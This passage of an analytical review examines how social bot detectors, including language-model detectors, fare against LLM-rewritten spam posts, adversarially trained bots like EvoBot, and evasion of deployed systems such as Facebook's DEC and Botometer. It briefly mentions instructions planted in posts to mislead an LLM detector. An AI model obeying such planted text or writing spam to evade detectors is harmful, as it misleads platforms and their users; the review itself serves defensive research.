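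Before any rewriting, Llama's accuracy was 90.8% and Gemma's 89.3%. Mistral labeled almost every account human and caught only 4.5% of the bots. Llama's and Gemma's results are surprisingly good, because Feng and colleagues had measured accuracies between 49% and 77% on the same collection for language models without special training, including much larger ones. Orenstein and Birman gave their models each account's whole collected posting history, which may explain part of the difference.

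All three models then rewrote the bots' posts using four methods. Three of these resembled the methods of Feng and colleagues. The fourth was new and directed the model to features such as a post's topic and sentiment. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Rewriting method | Llama: accuracy | Llama: bots caught | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99% | 89% | 87% |
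| Plain request | 81% | 77% | 64% | 34% |
| Examples to imitate | 89% | 91% | 64% | 36% |
| Feedback from a classifier | 86% | 88% | 57% | 22% |
| Guidance on features | 82% | 78% | 57% | 22% |

An accuracy of 57% may sound as if the detector still worked more than half the time, but Gemma caught fewer than a quarter of the bots. With equal numbers of bots and humans,

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

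On the posts that Mistral had rewritten with guidance on features, Gemma caught 65 of the 1,000 bots and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,000 humans. Its detection rate had fallen by 80 percentage points, from 86.5% to 6.5%, but its accuracy had fallen by only 39 points, to 50.05%. A detector that labelled every account human would have had an accuracy of 50%, because half the accounts were human.

The rewriting may not account for all of the measured loss. Llama's false positive rate was 17.7% in the first test and varied between 11.8% and 17.6% in the rewriting tests, even though the human accounts did not change, so something else must have differed between the runs. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the test on unaltered accounts about six months later, accuracy had dropped to 84.9% for Llama and 79.5% for Gemma. They suspect model updates caused the drop. Gemma still detected 65% of the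 unaltered bots in the repeat test, far more than the 22% to 36% it detected after rewriting. Llama's smaller losses are harder to separate from this variation.

Feng and colleagues found that ChatGPT detectors did better on posts reworded by ChatGPT than by LLaMA2, and suggested that a model may detect traces of its own writing. The newer results don't support this as a general rule. Among posts rewritten after a plain request, Llama did worst on the ones it had rewritten itself. Mistral, the weakest detector, was the most effective writer overall. Writing convincing posts and detecting bots seem to be separate abilities, so a platform cannot use a model's skill at detecting spam to estimate how useful it would be to a spammer.

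In their summary, Orenstein and Birman report a loss of up to 48%, but that figure comes from planting instructions for the detector in the posts, which is a different attack from mimicry.

### A detector that expects rewriting

They also built a defence, LSABRE, from several language models with different instructions. The models first vote on whether an account's posts look manipulated. If they vote yes, the system adds instructions intended to counter the manipulation before the detector classifies the account as bot or human.

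LSABRE was 86.2% accurate, catching 85.5% of the bots and wrongly flagging 13.0% of the humans. Without it, Llama and Gemma together averaged 72.5% accuracy against rewritten posts and caught 56% of the bots. But when its instructions listed typical signs of manipulation, Llama alone reached 85.2% accuracy against posts rewritten after a plain request, catching about 92% of the bots but flagging 21% of the humans. LSABRE's main advantage over this simpler defence is therefore fewer false positives.

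Some warnings increased the detector's false positives. When Orenstein and Birman told Llama that posts might contain manipulation but didn't describe the signs, its false positive rate rose from 15% to 36%. The voting stage has a similar problem. When Llama checked directly for rewriting, it wrongly classified the original posts of 37% of accounts as rewritten.

Orenstein and Birman describe LSABRE's false positive rate of about 13% as low and suitable for industrial use. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 5% of them spam, LSABRE would catch about 43,000 spam accounts and wrongly flag about 124,000 legitimate users. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which accounts to review further, but not for suspending them automatically.

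The defence was also tested only against planted instructions and the simplest rewriting method, a plain request to rewrite the spam. Orenstein and Birman chose this method because anyone can use it and because it hurt Llama most on average. But Gemma was more vulnerable to rewriting that used classifier feedback or guidance on features, and the researchers leave the defence against these methods to future work.

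### A writer and a detector that train each other

If rewritten posts fool a detector, a platform can retrain the detector on them, and a spam operator can then train its writing model against the new detector. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated four rounds of this contest in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, using 12 communities from the Twitter dataset TwiBot-22. Their writing model, EvoBot, was a version of the small model Llama-2-7b.

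The researchers first trained EvoBot on real people's posts. In each round, EvoBot wrote several alternative posts for a bot account, using summaries of the account and its neighbours. The detector, which also used profiles and the follow graph, rated how human the account looked with each alternative. Training pushed EvoBot towards the posts with the highest rating and away from those with the lowest. The researchers then replaced all the bots' posts with EvoBot's, trained a new detector on them, and combined it with the earlier detectors.

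EvoBot improved faster than the detector. The detector's F1 score against the version of EvoBot from the same round fell from 0.851 at the start to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. The small last drop suggests that the two were approaching a balance.

The detector trained on the original data had an F1 of 0.424 on the bots' own posts, 0.851 on posts from the first version of EvoBot and 0.393 on posts from the last. These figures come from different parts of the paper. If they are comparable, EvoBot's posts were at first much easier to detect than the ones they replaced, and after four rounds of training they were only slightly harder to detect.

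EvoBot's final posts were still longer than people's, averaging 176 characters compared with 94. EvoBot had learned to evade one detector, and another that gave more weight to length might have detected the posts more reliably.

Kong and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the contest ends with the model writing exactly as people do. A spammer would have difficulty meeting one of these conditions, which is that the information the model receives about its accounts follows the same pattern as real users' information. A spammer also has to advertise something in at least some posts, whereas EvoBot was built to simulate human behaviour and did not have to advertise anything. Its results therefore do not show how much a spammer could gain from the same training.

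Training against EvoBot also improved the detector, raising its F1 on the original bots from 0.424 to 0.561 and its accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the detector did not transfer well to other collections. Its accuracy was 44% on Cresci-15 and 53% on TwiBot-20, slightly better than the untrained version's 37% and 50% but worse than the 63% and 56% it would have reached by giving every account the more common label. The training taught the detector to handle more varied posts from similar communities, but did not make it accurate enough for a platform to use elsewhere.

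### Can account history replace text?

A platform could also give the text less weight and rely on features that a language model cannot rewrite. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared these two kinds of features using 2017 and 2018 data on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of which were bots.

One random forest used 24 features, including account age, numbers of followers and posts, and how quickly these had grown. Katyal groups all 24 under account history, although they include the structure of the user name and whether the profile has a picture, which an operator can change in a minute. Another random forest used 12 content features, such as the number of links and the length of the text. The history model had an AUC of 0.977, the content model 0.830, and the two combined 0.981.

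The content model's features came from the profile description and a single post, and most of them counted things such as words, links and exclamation marks. They did not capture what the post said, and the model could not compare posts with one another. The gap of 0.147 therefore shows only that this history model was better than this content model. A detector that read 200 posts might narrow the gap considerably.

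Katyal then simulated a spammer who used a language model, but did not run one. Instead, a program reduced the links, hashtags and mentions in the bots' posts to levels typical of people, removed long runs of capital letters and shortened repeated punctuation. On a separate test split, these changes lowered the content model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, the program directly replaced the bots' content features with values drawn from human accounts, without editing the posts, and the AUC fell to 0.466.

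The second result follows almost directly from the design. If the features of bots and humans come from the same distribution, no detector can do much better than guess, so the AUC should be near 0.5. Katyal treats the two tests as limits on the effect of a real language model. That is reasonable for these 12 features, but neither test shows where the AUC would fall between 0.785 and 0.466.

The history model's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout because neither program changed any feature the model used. The test therefore cannot show that account history resists evasion. To test that, Katyal would have had to give the bots the histories of accounts that operators can buy, such as the aged accounts that sellers had offered in bulk since at least 2012.

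The human accounts were also far from ordinary. The verified badge, which on the old Twitter mostly marked public figures and organisations, appeared on 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots. A detector using only the badge would have had an AUC of roughly 0.73 on these accounts. Judging by the average logarithms of the follower counts, a typical human account had about 9,800 followers and a typical bot about 175. Well-known people are much easier to distinguish from bots than people with 200 followers are. X has sold verification since late 2022, and Katyal accepts that the badge is now a weaker signal.

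Katyal also concedes that the method does not cover operators who patiently build up an account, or who steal or buy one. To catch them, Katyal suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour, as COMPA did, but does not test this. The recommendation to rely mainly on history and secondarily on text is therefore sound only against operators who keep using new, cheaply made accounts. Such operators may still be common, and a detector that forces them to buy better accounts raises their costs, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

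### When the text and the rest of the account disagree

Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, tested an even better disguise, which a language model could at best match. They replaced some bots' posts with matched posts that humans had written. A detector that read only the text performed much worse, while one that used the follow graph and one that combined several kinds of evidence stayed stable. The graph detector's stability was to be expected because, as in Katyal's experiment, the simulated operator changed only the text. Feng and colleagues had already shown what can happen when the operator also edits the follow list.

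CSC combines different kinds of evidence about an account when one kind has become unreliable. It trains separate detectors on the follow graph, the profile, the text and the account's behaviour. It adjusts their scores so that a given score means about the same probability in each, and then takes a weighted average. Without the adjustment, an overconfident score from the text detector for a well-written spam account could outweigh a more moderate score from the graph detector.

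Qian and colleagues also added a classifier that looks for conflicting signals, such as human-looking text from an account with a suspicious position in the graph. On TwiBot-22, it raised the F1 score only from 0.5953 to 0.5956, although in principle it should make better writing less effective at hiding an otherwise suspicious account. They describe its benefit as limited to accounts near the threshold or with strongly conflicting evidence.

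A platform that ignored text to guard against rewriting would also lose its most useful single source of evidence against bots that still write badly. On unaltered TwiBot-22 accounts, the text detector had the best F1 and AUC of the four separate detectors.

### Spam accounts that already use language models

All the rewriting experiments gave pre-ChatGPT bots new text or features. Accounts built around language models from the beginning may behave differently. Yang and Menczer (2024) describe a group of such accounts on Twitter in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They used heuristics to find 1,140 accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT, then checked them by hand.

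The accounts had invented identities and stolen pictures. They behaved alike, formed a dense cluster and interacted with one another. Fluent text did not hide these connections, which a detector that compared accounts could have detected. But the accounts are not a random sample of spam accounts that use language models. The heuristics could find only accounts that gave themselves away somehow, so they would have missed those of a more careful operator.

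Detectors trained on model-written posts can perform very well in tests. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two collections of bots that use language models. Its detector combines profile data and activity patterns with two existing tools that estimate whether a model wrote a text. One of the activity features measures how far a program can compress the sequence of an account's posts, reposts and replies, since repetitive sequences compress more. Wang and colleagues treat the text tools' results as clues rather than proof, because newer models can evade these tools.

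These results show that detectors can still find signs of bots in accounts that post model-written text, but they probably exaggerate how well TRACE-Bot would work on a platform. In the Fox8-23 collection, the bots were real accounts that posted text from language models, while the humans came from several older collections, including some from 2017 to 2019. TRACE-Bot uses each account's creation date, so it could have learned to distinguish between the collections instead of between bots and people. Hays and colleagues had found similar shortcuts in most of the public collections they examined. The other collection, BotSim-24, came from a simulation.

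A fairer test would use bots and humans from the same platform and period. Feng and colleagues could not collect newer accounts because X had ended free access to its data for researchers. The platforms have this data, and they can also see registration details and logins, which a language model cannot rewrite.

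## What detectors in service have lost and regained, 2011 to 2026

Platforms rarely publish how well their detectors work, although they have much better data than outside researchers. Facebook gave one of the first detailed accounts in *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), which describes the software that then checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day.

### How an attack and a defence take turns

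Stein and colleagues divide the contest between attacker and platform into four phases. In the first, the attack is running and the platform has not noticed. In the second, the platform has noticed but is still preparing a response, such as training a classifier. In the third, the response works but the attacker has not realised. In the fourth, the attacker knows and looks for a way around it. The attacker profits during the first two phases, so the platform tries to shorten those and lengthen the others.

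In one case, phishers used hijacked accounts to send the owners' friends messages with predictable subject lines. Facebook filtered the messages by their text, so the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread the messages over several parts of the site. Facebook then used users' spam reports and the senders' internet addresses, which forced the phishers to send through networks of infected computers around the world. That took far more effort than adding punctuation, so the fourth phase lasted longer.

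A platform can extend the third phase by hiding its response. Facebook hid a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except the account itself. Test messages then appear to get through, which removes the feedback that Lowd and Meek's spammer needed.

Stein and colleagues plot one phishing attack hour by hour. It began with a few accounts, but each victim who typed a password into the fake page gave the attacker another account to send from, and the attack's volume soon grew exponentially. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour, and the volume fell as it blocked messages and returned accounts to their owners. Stein and colleagues argue that speed can therefore matter more than precision. They prefer a false positive rate of 2% today, when the attack affects 1,000 users, to 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to the affected users, that is 20 mistakes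 instead of 1,000. The argument is strongest for attacks that spread through their victims' accounts, since a stock of idle aged accounts does not grow if a platform takes another day to find it.

Speed also limited which features Facebook could use. Simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, were up to date within 15 milliseconds. Features that combined a whole day's activity, such as the number of different people who had posted a link, could be a day old. The daily features were harder for an attacker to manipulate, but a fast attack could be over before they helped.

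### Spam about the Russian election

On 5 and 6 December 2011, after Russia's disputed parliamentary election, automated accounts flooded the Twitter hashtags people were using to discuss the result and the protests in Moscow. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, counted 25,860 such accounts, which sent 440,793 tweets at a rate of up to 1,846 a minute. The tweets mixed gibberish with partisan jeers. The accounts advertised nothing, but whoever ran them had probably bought them in bulk from sellers that also supplied ordinary spammers.

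When the researchers began their analysis a month later, Twitter had suspended 24,203 of the accounts, or 94%. The researchers used those suspensions to decide which accounts were spam and added only 1,657 others, whose registrations looked similar, so the 94% is not a detection rate. Every account in the study had already posted in the conversation, so the suspensions came too late to keep them out of it.

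The researchers also looked for the same registration patterns among all accounts that had signed up in the past year with a mail.ru e-mail address. They found 975,283 matching accounts, of which Twitter had suspended only 20%. In a hand-checked sample of 150, 4% were false matches. About 80% of the accounts were still idle, with no posts, followers or friends.

Thomas and colleagues report that search results ranked by relevance contained 53% fewer spam tweets during the attack than results listed by time. The ranking favoured popular tweets and accounts close to the searcher's own contacts, so it pushed spam out of view without identifying the accounts that sent it. Later descriptions of the incident credit Twitter's filters with catching about half of the spam. Lantern, for example, gives this figure in its summary of a 2013 study by Verkamp and Gupta and attributes it to Thomas and colleagues,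 who did not measure how much spam the filters caught. The confusion may come from their paper's conclusion, which describes the ranking as having eliminated 53% of the attack's tweets.

### Ten days of drift on Twitter

In *Statistical Features Based Real-time Detection of Drifted Twitter Spam*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date if nobody retrains it. They collected tweets with links on ten consecutive days and took 100,000 spam and 100,000 other tweets from each day. They counted a tweet as spam if the security company Trend Micro rated its link as malicious. Their classifiers judged each tweet separately, using 12 features, half of which described the sender, such as account age and number of followers. The classifiers ran on stored tweets, so the results show how a detector in service would decay, but they don't show how Twitter's own detector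 did.

A random forest trained on the first day's tweets caught 90% of that day's spam but less than 40% of the ninth day's. A single decision tree did about as badly. Both still classified more than 90% of legitimate tweets correctly, so anyone watching only for complaints from legitimate users would have missed the decline.

Spam changed much more from day to day than ordinary tweets did. The average age of the accounts that sent it ranged from 530 to 730 days, compared with 710 to 740 days for other senders. Chen and colleagues attribute drift in general to spammers trying to avoid detection, but they attribute the changes in age to Twitter blocking spam accounts and spammers replacing them, which can shift the average without any disguise. For example, if three spam accounts are 2, 6 and 10 days old, their average age is 6 days. If Twitter blocks the youngest, the average rises to 8,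 and it falls again when the spammer registers a replacement.

The worst day also looks more like a passing campaign than gradual adaptation. Chen and colleagues measured the change in each feature with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two days have the same distribution. For the number of digits in a spam tweet, the divergence from one day to the next was never above 0.04 until day 8. It then jumped to 0.46 between days 8 and 9 and again between days 9 and 10. The number of links per spam tweet changed similarly, but legitimate tweets showed no such jump. Apparently a large batch of differently written spam arrived on day 9 and was mostly gone by day 10. Its senders may have been evading Twitter's filter or just selling something else, and the data don't show which.

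Chen and colleagues built a scheme called Lfun to keep a detector current. It adds new tweets that the classifier labels as spam to the training data. It then selects 100 tweets whose classification is uncertain for a person to label. With these additions, the detection rate was above 90% on most days.

Much of this recovery came with more legitimate tweets wrongly flagged as spam. On the fifth day, Lfun's accuracy was at most 80% in a test with equal numbers of spam and legitimate tweets. At 80% accuracy, a detection rate of 90% implies a false positive rate of 30%. The rate is probably this high because Lfun adds mostly spam to the training data, which makes the classifier more likely to label any tweet as spam. The best ordinary classifier stayed below 74% accuracy in the same test, so Lfun did learn something useful about the new spam. But Chen and colleagues put the share of spam on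 Twitter at about 5%. At that share, among 100,000 tweets, the outdated detector would miss about 3,000 spam tweets and wrongly flag fewer than 9,500 legitimate ones, while the updated detector would miss 500 and wrongly flag about 28,500.

A platform also has to decide when to retrain. *Drifted Twitter Spam Classification Using Multiscale Detection Test on K-L Divergence* (2019) describes a method that tracks the same kind of divergence and retrains the classifier when a statistical test detects a shift.

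### Botometer as a public service

Outside researchers could not test Twitter's own detector directly, but they could test Botometer, the public service once called BotOrNot. For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) requested its scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They chose mostly easy cases. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots came from a website that collects bots whose makers openly label them as bots. The sample also included accounts used to train Botometer.

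Botometer had an AUC of 0.85 on all the accounts together, compared with the 0.94 its makers reported in 2017. It separated the US politicians from the bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for the German politicians was only 0.77.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then calculated how Botometer would perform if 15% of accounts were bots and a researcher counted every account scoring above 0.76 as a bot, a threshold an earlier study had used. It would catch 20% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged would be human. When they used the German politicians as the human accounts, it would catch about 10% of the bots, and 76% of the flagged accounts would be human. They checked the 27 politicians Botometer had wrongly flagged and found automation in only one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts.

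The assumed share of 15% has a weak basis. It is the top of a range of 9% to 15%. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) reports that Botometer's own makers estimated this range in 2017, using Botometer and a sample of 14 million active English-language accounts. If only 5% of accounts were bots, about 70% of the flagged accounts would be human at the same detection and false positive rates.

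Openly labelled bots have no disguise, so these results show how much a detector can miss before anybody tries to fool it, rather than how well evasion works. Even without a disguise, 27% of these bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another during the three months. A spammer or researcher therefore could not conclude from a single passing score that a new disguise had worked.

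In *Are we secure from bots?*, Kutlu, Selçuk and Torusdağ (2020) built their own bots, which Botometer did not detect. Two years later, in *Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022), the same team compared Botometer with three other detectors on public collections of accounts. They found that the detectors did well on the collections used in the detectors' original studies and much worse on others. Botometer was the best of the four. By then it had a newer version, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser considered better overall but still weak in languages other than English.

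### Facebook's use of neighbours

The strongest published evidence that a detector in service can remain effective comes from Deep Entity Classification, the Facebook system with more than 20,000 features. It classifies an account using only the properties of the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it, and of their connections. An operator can control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send.

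Averages over many neighbours also change slowly. If an account has 100 friends whose accounts are one year old on average, adding ten friends with ten-year-old accounts raises the average only to 1.8 years. The system draws a new random sample of up to 50 neighbours of each kind at every check, so the operator cannot know which ones will count.

A set of 240,000 careful human judgements is too small to train a classifier on 20,000 features, so Xu and colleagues trained it in two stages. First, they trained a neural network on the millions of less reliable labels to recognise four kinds of abusive account: fake, hijacked, spam and scam. Its last internal layer condensed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. They then trained seven decision trees on the human judgements, using only those 32 numbers. Adding this second stage more than doubled the detection rate on the hardest accounts at a precision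 of 95%. A conventional detector based on the accounts' own behaviour never reached that precision.

To estimate the effect in service, Xu and colleagues added the accounts that only this system had caught to those that every system had missed:

3.8% missed + 1.4% caught only by this system = 5.2%.

They conclude that without DEC, 5.2% of active accounts would have been abusive, so DEC reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27%. VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019) reported an earlier figure of 20%. Both figures may be too high. If an operator replaces a disabled account and DEC catches the replacement too, the sum can count both, though only one would have existed if DEC had not disabled the first.

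The estimate stayed steady for a month. Successful evasion should have raised the share of abusive accounts or reduced the share of them that only this system caught, and neither happened. The system's precision never fell below 97%. Facebook had previously seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours, but it had no such reports after this one went into service. However, a single month of data would not reveal operators who had adapted before it began or who were still ageing their accounts.

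Xu and colleagues admit that the system has little information about accounts that have few connections or are rarely active. They add that such accounts do little harm, but this is true of an aged account only until its owner starts to use it. They also argue that if an operator links many fake accounts to one another, the group will either be isolated from everyone else, which looks suspicious, or have links to real users whose features the operator does not control. This argument is sensible, but they did not test it with an attack, and the later RoBCtrl experiments showed that added links can badly mislead other graph-based detectors.

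Small trials of a new detector can be misleading. If a platform tries the detector on a few accounts, attackers still get most of their accounts through and have no reason to change tactics. The detector looks good until the platform applies it to everyone and attackers adapt. Studies on stored data have the same problem because attackers cannot respond to the detector.

### Why removals do not show what a platform missed

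Platforms most prominently publish the number of accounts they remove. According to Xu and colleagues, Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. Meta's figure for fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 was 1.1 billion. The decrease could mean that fewer people tried to register fake accounts, or that more of those accounts escaped. An invented example, in millions of accounts, shows why the count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

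| | Spam accounts registered | Removed | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Second year, if evasion improves | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| Second year, if detection improves | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |

Removals rise in the second row even though the platform misses four times as many accounts as in the first. In the third row, the platform misses fewer than half as many accounts as in the second, but removals fall.

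Removing spam also distorts what outsiders see. In late 2022, people who searched Twitter for news of protests in Chinese cities found mostly spam, and some analysts suspected a deliberate campaign by the Chinese government. Stanford FSI's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* argues that much of the apparent surge was an illusion, partly because Twitter had already removed older spam. If spammers post 1,000 messages every day and the platform deletes half of the remaining ones each day, a search will find 1,000 from today, 500 from yesterday and 250 from the day before. Spam will seem to double daily even though the posting rate is constant.

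A better measure is prevalence, the share of active accounts that are spam or otherwise abusive. Facebook estimated it from the 20,000 randomly chosen accounts that its reviewers labelled each day, which is a large enough sample to be useful. If the true share is 3.8%, the sampling error of one day's estimate is

√(0.038 × 0.962 / 20,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

so the estimate will usually fall between about 3.5% and 4.1%. An average over 30 days narrows this to about 0.05 points either way. Facebook would therefore notice if evasion raised the share by half a point.

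By this measure, little seems to have changed. The company's estimates for 2020 and the end of 2025 are both about 5%, though they are not quite comparable because the first is a share of monthly users and the second is a share of daily users.

Prevalence estimates also miss some accounts, because reviewers can only count those they recognise. The people who judged social spambots in 2017 missed three quarters of them, though Facebook's reviewers see far more information. A sample of the whole platform can also miss small campaigns. On a platform with two billion users, a sample of 20,000 would contain on average 0.26 accounts from a group the size of the one that disrupted the Russian hashtags. To measure such campaigns, a platform would have to sample separately from the hashtags or communities where it suspects an attack.

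Another method measures the detection rate directly, by planting known spam or bot accounts and counting how many the platform catches. Torusdağ and colleagues cite an experiment in which Twitter detected 31% of 120 bots. With so few bots, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. They also cite a study whose bots reportedly evaded the Facebook Immune System with a success rate of up to 80%. That figure is harder to interpret because the bots were meant to connect with users, so success may partly mean that people accepted their friend requests. Bots that researchers design may also differ from those that spammers use. Accounts bought from sellers, like those that researchers obtained from 2012 onwards, are more like the ones spammers use, and a platform could keep buying them to see whether its detection rate is falling.
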